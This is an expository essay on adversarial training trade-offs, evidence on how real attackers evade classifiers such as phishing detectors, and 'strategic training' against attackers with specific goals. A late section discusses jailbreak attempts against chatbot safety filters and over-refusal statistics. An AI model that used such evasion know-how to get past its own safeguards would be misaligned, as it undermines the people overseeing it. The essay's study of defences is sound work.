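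Learning to resist an attacker with a maximum-norm budget $\epsilon$ takes many more examples. A number proportional to $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ is enough to reach an adversarial error of 1%. If the noise is at the upper end of that range and there are fewer examples than a constant multiple of $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$, every learning algorithm has an expected adversarial error close to 50%. For inputs with $d = 3{,}072$ values, like CIFAR-10 photographs, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55.

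A few noisy examples give only a rough estimate of the class centre. In the proof, the attacker subtracts this estimate from inputs of one class and adds it to inputs of the other, after which the examples no longer help to tell the classes apart. This fixed shift for each class works against every classifier trained on those examples, so the attacker doesn't need to know which one he faces.

The amount of extra data needed depends on the data distribution. Schmidt and colleagues also analysed inputs whose features are all $+1$ or $-1$. Rounding every feature to the nearer of those values undoes any shift smaller than 1, so one example is again enough. A rounding layer reduced the data needed on MNIST, whose images are nearly black and white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. Under attack, their CIFAR-10 network classified almost all training images correctly, but only 47% of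 test images.

These results explain why adversarial accuracy is low, but not why clean accuracy falls. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) explains the fall using a curve-fitting problem. Ordinary training fits a simple curve through a few points. Robust training also has to fit altered copies of those points, which bends the curve into a staircase, and with few points the staircase is inaccurate between them. As the number of points grows, the gap in clean error between the two methods shrinks. With points along the whole line, the staircase would have a lower error than the simple curve.

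The extra points don't need human labels. In robust self-training, an ordinary classifier labels a large collection of unlabelled inputs, and the robust classifier trains on those too. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) proves that this removes the trade-off in linear regression. The clean error is no higher than after ordinary training, and the robust error is as low as it can be. On CIFAR-10, with additional unlabelled photographs, the method had lower clean and robust error than standard adversarial training at every size of the labelled training set. This comparison with adversarial training shows that lack of data causes part of the accuracy loss on photographs, but not that enough data would remove it.

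More data can also widen the gap. When Tsipras and colleagues trained on small subsets of MNIST, adversarial training raised clean accuracy because the altered images acted as additional training data. The loss appeared only as the training set grew and ordinary training improved faster. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (2020) proves that this can happen in simple models too. A defender therefore can't count on more data to shrink the gap at every scale. Still, the leading CIFAR-10 network, trained with 300 million additional synthetic images, is only about a percentage point less accurate than a smaller, ordinary network of the same family, so limited data and network size probably account for much of the loss on that dataset.

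### Classifiers that are too simple

Nakkiran offers another explanation in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (2019). For a particular classification problem, he showed that every linear classifier satisfies

$$\text{adversarial error} + (\text{clean error})^{\gamma} \ge 1$$

for some positive constant $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ were $1/2$, for example, a clean error of 1% would imply an adversarial error of at least 90%. Nakkiran's interpretation is that robustness conflicts with simplicity rather than with accuracy, and that a more complex classifier could have both. Mądry and colleagues' small networks, some of which gave every image the same label under adversarial training, fit this explanation.

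Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, examined the opposite extreme, in which the classifier can be any division of the input space into two regions. They compared the classifier that minimises adversarial error with the Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible clean error for a known distribution. For an attack budget $\epsilon$, the two classifiers' regions differ by a distance of at most a constant times $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, or a constant times $\epsilon$ if the Bayes classifier's boundary is smooth enough, where the constants do not depend on $\epsilon$. A flexible classifier can therefore resist small attacks with only a small shift in its boundary.

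This result requires both classes to have densities that vary smoothly near the boundary, and one class to become clearly more likely with distance from it. The result also bounds a distance, which Morris and colleagues call geometric accuracy. The loss of clean accuracy depends on how many inputs lie between the two boundaries and how clear-cut their labels are.

The theorem also doesn't imply that a realistic training set would be large enough. In the finite-data version, the number of examples needed grows at least as fast as $\epsilon^{-3d/2}$. For $\epsilon = 8/255$ and $d = 3{,}072$ input values, that number has almost 7,000 digits. Photographs have much structure that this analysis doesn't use, so the figure isn't an estimate of what real training requires. But it does mean that the theorem can't be used to determine how much accuracy today's networks need to lose.

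### A trade-off with unlimited data

In October 2026, Kumano described a theoretical case where neither more data nor a more flexible classifier removes the loss of accuracy. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* covers transformers, the type of network behind language models, used as in-context learners. An in-context learner receives a few labelled examples with a new input and classifies the input without changing its parameters.

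The tasks have two classes with normally distributed inputs, means $\mu$ and $-\mu$, and a shared covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records the variance of each feature and how the features vary together. On unaltered inputs, the most accurate classifier of any kind is linear, with weights $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. Against an attacker with a Euclidean budget, the best classifier is also linear, but its weights are

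$$(\Sigma + \tau I)^{-1}\mu,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\tau$ grows with the budget.

Suppose one feature has mean $\pm 1$ and standard deviation 1, while another, independent of it, has mean $\pm 0.3$ and standard deviation 0.1. The second feature has a smaller signal but is far more reliable, so the best weights for clean accuracy are 1 and 30. These weights give 99.9% clean accuracy, but only 5.7% accuracy against an attacker with a Euclidean budget of 0.5, who can cancel the second feature's signal of 0.3. The best weights against this attacker are about 0.60 and 0.44, which give 72.5% adversarial accuracy and 88.8% clean accuracy. The defender loses 11 points of clean accuracy despite knowing the distribution exactly and using the best possible classifier against this attack.

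If the features were independent and equally noisy, adding $\tau$ would shrink all the weights by the same factor, so the predictions would stay the same and robustness would not reduce accuracy. Schmidt and colleagues' model has this form, which is why enough data removes the trade-off there. The result also fits Morris and colleagues' bound, which becomes small only for small budgets. A budget of 0.5 is large compared with the second feature's signal.

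Kumano proved that a transformer with enough layers, adversarially trained on many such tasks, approaches the lowest possible adversarial error on tasks it hasn't seen. The excess error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T} + 1/N$, where $T$ is the number of training tasks and $N$ the number of labelled examples per task. But the loss of clean accuracy persists even when both are infinite.

Experiments with ordinary six-layer transformers used two-class tasks from photograph collections. On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0% and raised adversarial accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8%. On Caltech-256, clean accuracy fell from 78.0% to 74.6% while adversarial accuracy rose from 23.8% to 62.4%. Because the data were finite and their distributions unknown, these experiments don't show how much of the clean accuracy loss was unavoidable.

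### Faults in the training objective

A training method can also lose accuracy that the data would have allowed it to keep. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, began by splitting adversarial error into two parts:

$$\text{adversarial error} = \text{clean error} + \text{boundary error}.$$

The boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that an allowed change would push across a decision boundary. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had an adversarial error of 54.2%, the sum of 12.7% clean error and 41.5% boundary error.

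Standard adversarial training computes a single loss on altered images, which mixes the two parts. Zhang and colleagues' method, TRADES, gives each its own term:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(\theta,x,y) + \lambda \max_{\delta\in S} D\big(f_\theta(x), f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

Here $f_\theta(x)$ is the network's class probabilities, and $D$ measures how much they differ between the original image and the altered one. The defender chooses $\lambda$, and a higher value favours robustness over clean accuracy. The second term doesn't use the correct label and penalises a change towards any class, so TRADES still trains the network against an attacker who is satisfied with any error.

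The split holds for every classifier by definition, so it doesn't explain why reducing boundary error tends to increase clean error. It lets the defender choose how much clean error to accept in exchange for less boundary error.

Robey and colleagues blame the surrogate loss. Their example of the nearly undecided network shows that an alteration can raise cross-entropy a great deal without causing an error. The defender has good reason to minimize cross-entropy because, when suitably scaled, it is an upper bound on the number of errors. But an attacker who raises that bound may not cause any errors, so the defender may end up training on alterations that were never dangerous.

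Their alternative attack, BETA ("best targeted attack"), works with the network's class scores, written $s_\theta$. A classifier makes an error when a wrong class $j$ has a higher score than the correct class $y$, so the attack maximises that difference directly:

$$\max_{j\ne y}\ \max_{\delta\in S}\ \big[s_\theta(x+\delta)_j - s_\theta(x+\delta)_y\big].$$

A positive maximum means the attacker has found an error, while a negative one means no allowed change produces an error. The defender then minimises cross-entropy at the change BETA finds.

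The game is "non-zero-sum" only in that the attacker and defender optimize different formulas. Both formulas stand in for the same error count, which the attacker wants to raise and the defender wants to lower, so the attacker's motives are unchanged. Ehrenberg and colleagues also call their approach a non-zero-sum game, but they mean that the attacker has his own aims and may gain nothing from some of the defender's errors.

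The table shows Robey and colleagues' results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They measured adversarial accuracy with a version of PGD that sets its own step size. The first two columns of figures are for the best network saved during training, and the last column is for the network at the end of training.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Adversarial accuracy at the end |
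|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 10 steps | 83.7% | 44.4% | 42.6% |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.6% | 43.3% | 41.3% |
| BETA, 5 steps | 87.0% | 41.4% | 41.0% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.4% | 44.3% | 44.1% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.1% | 45.3% | 45.3% |

With ten steps, BETA matches the adversarial accuracy of standard adversarial training and gains 1.7 points of clean accuracy. A ResNet-18 trained without attacks reaches about 93% clean accuracy, so replacing the attacker's formula recovers less than a fifth of the loss. The replacement has a larger effect on robust overfitting, in which adversarial accuracy on test images peaks during training and then declines. Against a ten-step PGD attack, the accuracy of the standard adversarially trained network fell from a peak of 46.7% to 39.9% at the end of training, while that of the ten-step BETA network fell only from 45.7% to 45.4%.

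The results with 5 and 20 steps suggest that the trade-off remains after the correction. A more thorough search during training raises adversarial accuracy and lowers clean accuracy, as we would expect if the drop in clean accuracy came mainly from resisting real errors.

### Altered images that no longer fit their labels

Adversarial training keeps the original label on every altered image. If an allowed change turns a handwritten 3 into something that people would read as an 8, the classifier learns to label an 8 as a 3. The mistake is then in the perturbation set, which should contain only changes that preserve the correct label.

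Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that robust classifiers can have this problem. They made small changes to images, within the perturbation set, that altered the class according to human judges but not the classifier's prediction. This is the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example. Some of the classifiers were mathematically proven to keep the same prediction under any change of this size. For these images the guarantee was harmful, because the prediction should have changed.

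Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) found signs of the same problem on CIFAR-10. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, they measured how adversarial accuracy grows with network size, the amount of training data and the quality of synthetic images, and predicted from the trend that it would level off at about 90%. They also showed people altered images that had fooled their best network, which still leads the main CIFAR-10 track. From this small study, they estimated that human accuracy under attack would also level off near 90%, because some altered images no longer matched their labels.

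That estimate can be right even though classes in image datasets are widely separated, because the separation is measured between existing photographs, and an attacker doesn't have to turn one photograph into another. A 32-by-32-pixel picture of an animal may already be ambiguous, and a small change can be enough to make it look more like a different class. The results of Wang and colleagues' RAAT method are consistent with this, since weaker alterations of images near a boundary reduced adversarial accuracy very little.

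Both studies measured accuracy on altered images, so it is unclear how much clean accuracy a defender loses because of mislabelled images. Mislabelled images can't account for the whole loss, because Tsipras and colleagues' network lost 2.6 points with a budget of only 2/255. That budget allows each value to change by at most two brightness steps, which would hardly ever make a person see a different object.

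### Where the attacker's motives come in

The remedies for scarce data, simple classifiers, a misleading surrogate and an oversized perturbation set don't change the attacker's motives. More images, a larger network, BETA and a smaller budget all help against an attacker who accepts any error. Motives could still matter indirectly, because resisting fewer kinds of error might take less data or a smaller network. But accuracy losses with these causes aren't in themselves evidence that the assumed attacker is too hostile.

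The attacker's motives could matter most under the explanation based on fragile features, when there are more than two classes. Suppose a classifier sorts equal numbers of dogs, cats and trucks. One strong feature separates animals from vehicles perfectly, and no allowed change can reverse it. Only weak features, like the 900 above, separate dogs from cats. If an adversary can reverse those features, a robust classifier has to guess whether an animal is a dog or a cat. It gets all the trucks and half the animals right, for a clean accuracy of about 67%.

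An attacker who gains only when the classifier mistakes an animal for a vehicle, or a vehicle for an animal, has no reason to perturb the weak features. The defender can keep using them and reach a clean accuracy of about 99.9% with the same perturbation set, data and network. An attacker who gains only when the classifier confuses dogs and cats is just as selective, but defending against him lowers clean accuracy as much as defending against the worst-case adversary.

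## Do real attackers try to cause any error they can?

The classifier for dogs, cats and trucks could keep its accuracy only because its attackers gained nothing from making it confuse dogs and cats. Strategic training can therefore help in practice only if real attackers are selective about the errors they cause, and if preventing the errors they don't want would reduce accuracy. Most of the evidence on real attackers comes from computer security, especially spam, malware and phishing (websites that imitate a company's login page to steal passwords).

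### Five kinds of constraint

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, asked which security problems the standard threat model describes. In nearly all the papers on defences they surveyed, the attacker receives a random input from the data and may change it only within a norm ball. They compared this with a list of five constraints that an attacker might face, from the tightest to the loosest:

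1. **Indistinguishable change.** The attacker receives an input and may make only changes that a person could not detect.
2. **Content-preserving change.** The attacker receives an input and may change it visibly, as long as the content survives. A picture of a particular person must still clearly show that person.
3. **Non-suspicious input.** The attacker may create any input that would look real to a person, such as a disguise that has to get past security guards as well as a camera.
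4. **Content-constrained input.** The attacker may create any input that does a certain job. Spam has to deliver its advertisement, and malware has to run.
5. **Unconstrained input.** The attacker may submit anything, like a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition.

Their example of the second kind is a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match to people who haven't paid. An automated system compares streams with the copyrighted broadcast and shuts down any that match. To avoid a match, real pirates crop the picture or re-film it from a television screen. Viewers will notice the changes, but they also want the stream to stay up.

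Gilmer and colleagues found no compelling example of the first kind, although it matches the norm ball most closely. Attackers may prefer a subtle change because it takes longer to discover, but they can make an obvious one if no subtle change works. The norm ball is also a poor model of what people notice. Moving a whole photograph sideways by one pixel is hard to see, yet it usually changes the pixel values by far more than the budget allows.

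The road-sign attacks researchers often cite have a similar problem. A saboteur who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over or cover it with a bag, which works on every car and requires no knowledge of machine learning. Signs also blow over in the wind, so cars need to cope with missing signs anyway. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) likewise found it unclear how the standard threat model applies to classifiers in use.

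To show how much the perturbation set matters, Gilmer and colleagues tested Mądry and colleagues' network for handwritten digits, which nobody had yet broken within its own norm ball. When they changed only the background of each image and left the digit readable, the network's accuracy fell to zero.

They also pointed out that an attacker who can submit many inputs may not need to alter any of them, because he can wait for an ordinary error. Adversarial training makes this attack easier, since it typically raises the error rate on CIFAR-10 from 4% to 12%. Someone who submits random photographs until one is misclassified would need about 25 attempts on average against an ordinary network and 8 against an adversarially trained one.

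Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, disagreed with his colleagues. He thought the number of errors matters less to security than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. For almost every image, an attacker can compute a small change that makes an undefended network misclassify it, and so can cause errors at will. Goodfellow would choose between clean and adversarial accuracy by estimating how often attackers appear, since it is unrealistic to assume that they never do or always do.

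### Too harsh about aims, too lenient about abilities

Gilmer and colleagues classify the pirate's attack as untargeted because he succeeds whenever the system fails to match his stream. Standard adversarial training therefore matches his goal for his own stream quite well, but it covers much smaller changes to the stream than he can make.

The pirate is still more selective than an adversary, who gains from either kind of error the system can make. The pirate gains when it passes a pirated stream but not when it blocks somebody else's lawful one, so his utility matrix has one positive cell instead of two. Spammers, phishers and malware writers have the same one-sided goal.

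The standard threat model can thus assume attackers want a wider range of errors than they do, while underestimating what they can do to cause them. A defender who corrects only the first mistake may recover some accuracy. Correcting the second will often reduce accuracy, as it did when Tsipras and colleagues raised the perturbation budget on CIFAR-10. Gilmer and colleagues' criticism is mostly about attackers' abilities, so it doesn't show that a realistic threat model would make training less conservative overall.

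A defender also faces more than one attacker. Spammers all want a spam filter to accept spam as legitimate mail, so the defender has only that kind of error to prevent, however many spammers there are. In face recognition, though, a shoplifter may want the system not to recognise him, while a burglar may want it to mistake him for a particular employee. Each wants only one kind of error, but a defender who has to stop both, and others with different targets, must prevent many more. The premise that attackers want only some errors is therefore most useful for filters that separate bad inputs from good ones.

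### Do attackers use the methods that training simulates?

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for evidence of adversarial examples outside the laboratory. The idea came from a 2022 research seminar where participants from industry kept saying that "real attackers guess". The researchers first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI systems, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient computations.

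They then obtained data from a security company whose phishing detector used deep learning. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 phishing pages, which experts had to check by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a small subset of the rest and found evasion techniques that had been known for decades. *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients* comes with screenshots of 100 such pages.

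According to PromptRiskDB, a secondhand source that reproduces a summary of the case, the most common tricks were restyled company names (25), blurred logos (23) and cropping (20). These counts agree with the paper's general finding. The site also reports that the pages got past only the component that compares a page's appearance with known brands, and that other parts of the detection system still identified them.

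A 2021 contest suggests why attackers might not bother with gradients. Contestants had to get phishing pages past a detector whose workings they couldn't see, using as few test submissions as possible. The winning team needed 320 and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team was the first to hand in a solution, and the winners were the last. For a criminal, the quicker solution may well be better, even if it uses more submissions.

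Attacks on classifiers whose workings the attacker can't see may also be harder than research papers suggest. Papers have reported success rates above 95% against image classifiers with fewer than 1,000 submissions. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* tested attacks directly on commercial cloud services and found them less effective than reported, partly because of common mistakes in the earlier experiments.

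None of this proves that attackers never compute gradients, and Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that "We cannot prove it (yet)". Their sample contained pages that made the detector uncertain. If a phisher had computed an alteration that made the detector confident that his page was innocent, the page would not have been in the sample. The incident database has a similar gap, because somebody has to notice and report an attack, and the most successful attacks are the least likely to be noticed. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the claim for systems that detect network intrusions, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues, so it adds no independent evidence.

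The finding is also about attackers' methods. A phisher who computes gradients wants the same error as one who blurs a logo, so evidence that attackers guess supports assuming a different perturbation set or a less knowledgeable attacker. All of these 9,000 pages were phishing pages, which is more useful for understanding the attackers' goals. Their makers gained if the detector passed them as legitimate and had no reason to make it block a real bank.

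### Phishing pages that detectors missed

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, avoided one of these sampling problems by studying pages that detectors had missed. They started with 15.7 million phishing addresses reported between July 2021 and July 2023, of which about 6.1 million were still reachable. After removing error pages and limiting near-duplicates, they had 451,514 pages imitating 270 brands.

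They tested seven detectors that compare a page's appearance with known brands, then inspected 1,000 missed pages for each of six of the detectors. For the four detectors that rely on logos, they could sort the misses into pages with visible changes, such as a missing or recoloured logo, and pages whose logo closely resembled the original. The table also shows how many phishing pages each detector caught in a smaller sample of 4,190, and how many of 2,500 snapshots of legitimate websites it wrongly flagged.

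| Detector | Phishing pages caught | Legitimate snapshots flagged | Misses with visible changes | Misses with similar logos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhishIntention | 49.1% | 0% | 55.5% | 44.5% |
| Phishpedia | 57.2% | 16.2% | 73.6% | 26.4% |
| Involution | 60.6% | 4.0% | 76.0% | 24.0% |
| PhishZoo | 76.1% | 93.9% | 35.1% | 64.9% |

Visible changes account for most of the misses by three of the four detectors. Some of these changes may not have been attempts at evasion. Outdated logos were the largest category for Phishpedia, at 19.4% of all misses, and a phisher could easily use an old logo out of carelessness.

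The similar logos are harder to interpret. Phishpedia flags a logo if its similarity to a known one is at least 0.83. Among 206 misses with a similar, correctly located logo, 190 scored between 0.6 and 0.83. Ji and colleagues suggest that some attackers may be adjusting logos to stay just below the threshold while still convincing people. But that range is wide, and every miss of this type has to score below the threshold. Ordinary differences between a copied logo and the one on file could produce the same pattern.

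Ji and colleagues also ran their own test, in which they altered the logos of 110 brands and gave the pages false addresses that resembled the real ones. Phishpedia flagged 67.7% of the pages with unaltered logos, 58.8% after small computed perturbations, and 53.0% after visible changes such as recolouring or a different font. The visible changes, which adversarial training usually leaves out, therefore reduced detection more than the small perturbations it prepares classifiers for.

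Some attackers avoid showing the classifier anything suspicious. Bolster, a company that takes down phishing sites, says it found close to 100 sites that pass a victim's login on to the real service during ten months of work for a large American insurer. None of the pages that victims clicked on asked for a password. They led to a second page that did, so a filter examining the first would have found no login form. This is a vendor's account of a single customer, but it describes a kind of attack that robustness to altered images would not stop.

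Ji and colleagues took their pages from reports, Apruzzese and colleagues took theirs from a detector that was uncertain about them, and Bolster found its pages through its own searches. None of these collections can show how common each technique is among phishing pages that nobody noticed. This gap weakens the conclusion about methods more than the conclusion about goals, because even an unnoticed phishing page earns money only by passing as legitimate. Unnoticed attacks matter more where the attacker isn't after money. A saboteur who wants to discredit a system might be satisfied with any error, and researchers have no comparable collection of attacks by saboteurs.

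People who attack a classifier for fun can come close to being adversaries. Gilmer and colleagues collected pictures that had fooled a popular phone app that identifies hot dogs. The pictures included a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume. The people who posted them on Twitter wanted a funny mistake, and nothing was at stake.

### Attacks on businesses

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) argues that most companies don't need adversarially robust classifiers. It examines eight cases, mostly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It excludes cases that lacked detailed references or relied on human effort alone, which probably removed many of the simple attacks that Apruzzese and colleagues found to be typical.

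In five of the eight cases, the attack was meant to make a system accept or overlook something it shouldn't:

- Researchers found that they could make the antivirus program Cylance treat malware as harmless by adding text associated with trusted software.
- Others built a copy of a spam filter from the company Proofpoint and used it to find messages that the original would pass.
- Criminals in China used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a face-recognition check at a government tax office, and obtained $77 million with fraudulent invoices.
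- An academic team designed a printed patch for a hat that stops a system from recognising the wearer.
- Another team produced a sound that makes a voice-recognition system accept the wrong speaker.

The other three cases involved stolen or leaked models and data. The first three attackers, and an impostor who uses the sound, gain only if the system accepts something it should reject. The hat is the closest to an untargeted attack, since its wearer would usually be happy with any wrong name.

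These cases support the view that attackers are selective, but Raff and colleagues describe criminals profiting from the attack in only one of the five, the tax fraud. The Cylance and Proofpoint attacks were vulnerability disclosures, and the last two were academic demonstrations. In those four, the attacker's motive is partly the researcher's guess about who might use the technique.

Raff and colleagues also calculate when a robust classifier is worth having. Let $A$ be the accuracy of the ordinary classifier, $z$ the accuracy lost by making it robust, and $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs $c_n$ and a successful attack costs $c_a$. They assume that every attack on the ordinary classifier succeeds, while the robust one is as accurate under attack as it is otherwise. Leaving aside the expense of training, the robust classifier is better when

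$$p\,c_a\,(A-z) > (1-p)\,c_n\,z.$$

The left side is the harm that robustness prevents by stopping attacks, and the right side is the harm it adds through ordinary errors. When accuracy is 95%, 1% of inputs are attacks, and a successful attack does as much harm as an ordinary error, robustness is worthwhile only if it lowers accuracy by less than 0.95 percentage points. If a successful attack does ten times as much harm, the limit rises to 8.7 points.

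A selective attacker affects both sides of this inequality. He picks the errors that pay, which are often the ones that hurt the defender most, so $c_a$ may be far higher than $c_n$ and the case for resisting those errors becomes stronger. At the same time, the defender may be able to lower $z$ by no longer resisting the others. (Some fraud detectors are trained on such costs and gains directly.)

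The assumption about robust classifiers is generous, since the leading CIFAR-10 network is 20 points less accurate under attack than on unaltered images. The recommendation also depends on estimates of $p$, which Raff and colleagues acknowledge are their own judgments. For the average company, they consider attacks by someone who knows everything about the classifier impractical, and evasion with partial knowledge realistic. They often prefer other protections, such as requiring registration or checking a random sample of predictions by hand. They say preparing for the worst case may be justified for governments, banks and companies whose models become part of other firms' products.

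### Filters for language models

Chatbot safety filters, which screen requests and answers for harmful content, are built against attackers who want to get harmful requests through. Hardly anyone would disguise a harmless request to have it refused. If excessive caution came only from assuming that attackers want any error, these filters should rarely refuse harmless requests.

A simple example shows why they may do so anyway. Suppose a filter gives every request a score and refuses those above a threshold. Harmless and harmful requests are equally common, and their scores are normally distributed around $-1$ and $+1$ respectively, with a standard deviation of 1. An attacker can shift a score by 0.5.

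An adversary would raise the scores of harmless requests and lower those of harmful ones, which moves the two centres to $-0.5$ and $0.5$. The best threshold is halfway between them, at 0, where it would be without an attacker. If attackers instead disguise only harmful requests, the centres are $-1$ and $0.5$, and the best threshold drops to $-0.25$.

| Threshold | Harmless requests refused | Disguised harmful requests caught |
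|---|---|---|
| 0 (attacker wants any error) | 15.9% | 69.1% |
| −0.25 (attacker wants harmful requests let through) | 22.7% | 77.3% |

The more accurate threat model makes the filter refuse more harmless requests. The filter isn't needlessly conservative, because the extra refusals help stop attacks that people really attempt. This example leaves out that a neural network can also change which features it uses, so knowing the attacker's goal may still improve clean accuracy in other cases, as it did with the animals and trucks.

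Early chatbots refused many harmless requests. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe prompts for their independent benchmark *XSTest*, many of which resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of them outright. The prompts were chosen to be difficult, so the rate in ordinary use would have been much lower. The benchmark also tests the chatbot's own caution rather than that of a separate filter.

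Developers report much lower refusal rates on real traffic. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic describe filters for the company's Claude models. Testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours on an early version without finding a general way around it, but it refused too many harmless requests to be practical. An improved version raised the refusal rate on users' conversations by only 0.38 percentage points and cut the success rate of a large set of artificially generated attacks from 86% to 4.4%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Anthropic's follow-up, reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic. Some of the refused requests may have been harmful, so the share of harmless requests refused could be lower.

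Anthropic's own measurements need independent confirmation, and a low average rate of unnecessary refusals can hide a much higher rate for people such as biologists, whose legitimate questions resemble the forbidden ones. Still, for all three versions of its filter, Anthropic assumed that the attacker wanted to get harmful information out of the model. It reduced unnecessary refusals by building better classifiers, without narrowing the attacker's assumed goal any further.

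## How can an attacker's goals be built into training?

Anthropic built its filters on the assumption that attackers want harmful requests let through. Strategic training, which Ehrenberg and colleagues propose, lets a defender make an assumption like this for every pair of classes and train the classifier to match. The perturbation set and the training loop stay the same, but the algorithm looks for the alteration that gains the assumed attacker most, instead of the one that raises the classifier's loss most.

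Resisting some errors and ignoring others is an older idea. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) describes "targeted robustness", which a classifier has if no allowed change can push an input into one particular class. Researchers have mainly used it to relax the tests they run on classifiers, for example when checking every wrong class is impractical. Strategic training takes its economics from strategic classification, which studies people, such as loan applicants, who alter their own data. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) describes the field's standard assumption that people make a change only if a favourable decision is worth more to them than what they must give up to make it.

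### The attack that maximises utility

Write $u(y, \hat{y})$ for the attacker's gain when the classifier predicts $\hat{y}$ for an input whose true class is $y$. These gains are the cells of the utility matrix. If $h_\theta(x)$ is the class that the network predicts for $x$, the attacker chooses

$$\delta_u(x,y) \in \arg\max_{\delta \in S}\ u\big(y,\, h_\theta(x+\delta)\big).$$

In words, he looks at every class that some allowed change can produce, and makes a change that produces the most valuable one. A defender who knows $u$ then trains on the results:

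$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta,\, x+\delta_u(x,y),\, y)\big].$$

The defender's loss $L$ still penalizes every error, whether or not an attacker wanted it. A photograph that the network misclassifies without an attacker's involvement raises the loss exactly as it would in ordinary training.

Suppose a classifier correctly reads ten photographs of stop signs. Within the perturbation set, an attacker can make it read four of them as "yield", or one of those four as "speed limit" instead. He can't change the prediction for the other six. How many errors he causes depends on what he gains from each kind of error.

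| Attacker | Gain from "yield" | Gain from "speed limit" | Stop signs misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains from nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 of 10 |
| Wants "speed limit" | 0 | 1 | 1 of 10 |
| Wants "yield" | 1 | 0 | 4 of 10 |
| Adversary | 1 | 1 | 4 of 10 |
| Wants either, prefers "speed limit" | 1 | 3 | 4 of 10 |

Knowing the attacker's goal helps the defender only when the attacker wants errors that are hard to cause. The classifier has an adversarial accuracy of 60%, but its strategic accuracy is 90% against an attacker who wants it to output "speed limit". An attacker who wants "yield" has an equally narrow goal but lowers accuracy as much as the adversary does, because "yield" is the error this classifier makes most easily.

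In the last row, the attacker turns one sign into "speed limit" and three into "yield", for a total gain of 6. The size of his gains determines which error he causes on the sign where he has a choice, but the number of errors depends only on which cells of the matrix are positive. Ehrenberg and colleagues also consider graded utilities like this one, though a matrix of zeros and ones is enough for most of the framework.

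### Several possible goals

A defender will rarely know $u$ exactly. Strategic training therefore accepts an incentive uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$, which contains every utility matrix that the defender thinks the attacker might have, and prepares for the most damaging one:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{u\in\mathcal{U}}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta,\, x+\delta_u(x,y),\, y)\big].$$

This describes one attacker with a fixed but unknown goal. Taking the maximum separately for each input would allow for several attackers with different goals, and the loss would be at least as high.

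The method still trains against a worst case, but only over the goals that the defender considers possible. If the defender considers every goal possible, strategic training "resorts to adversarial learning", as Ehrenberg and colleagues put it. The possible utility matrices then include the adversary's, and no other matrix leads to more errors, because the adversary causes an error wherever any allowed change can.

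At the other extreme, an empty set means that there is no attacker to prepare for. Nobody alters the inputs, and the objective becomes that of ordinary training. A set that contains only the all-zero matrix has the same effect. Between these extremes, for any fixed classifier and perturbation set,

$$\text{clean error} \;\le\; \text{strategic error} \;\le\; \text{adversarial error}.$$

For the ten stop signs and an attacker who wants them classified as "speed limit", the three errors are 0, 1/10 and 4/10. Adding matrices to $\mathcal{U}$ can raise the second error but cannot lower it.

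A strategically trained network's clean accuracy doesn't have to fall between those of an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one. The inequality doesn't guarantee this ordering, because it compares three measurements of one classifier, and each kind of training produces a different classifier. The chatbot filter with normally distributed scores is an exception to the ordering. Moving its threshold to suit attackers who disguise only harmful requests raised accuracy against them from 76.6% to 77.3%, but lowered clean accuracy from 84.1% to 83.4%.

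### Attackers with nothing to gain

The left half of the inequality depends on two assumptions. The first is that the attacker gains nothing from a correct prediction, so the diagonal of the matrix is zero and no other cell is lower. The second is that an attacker with nothing to gain does not change the input.

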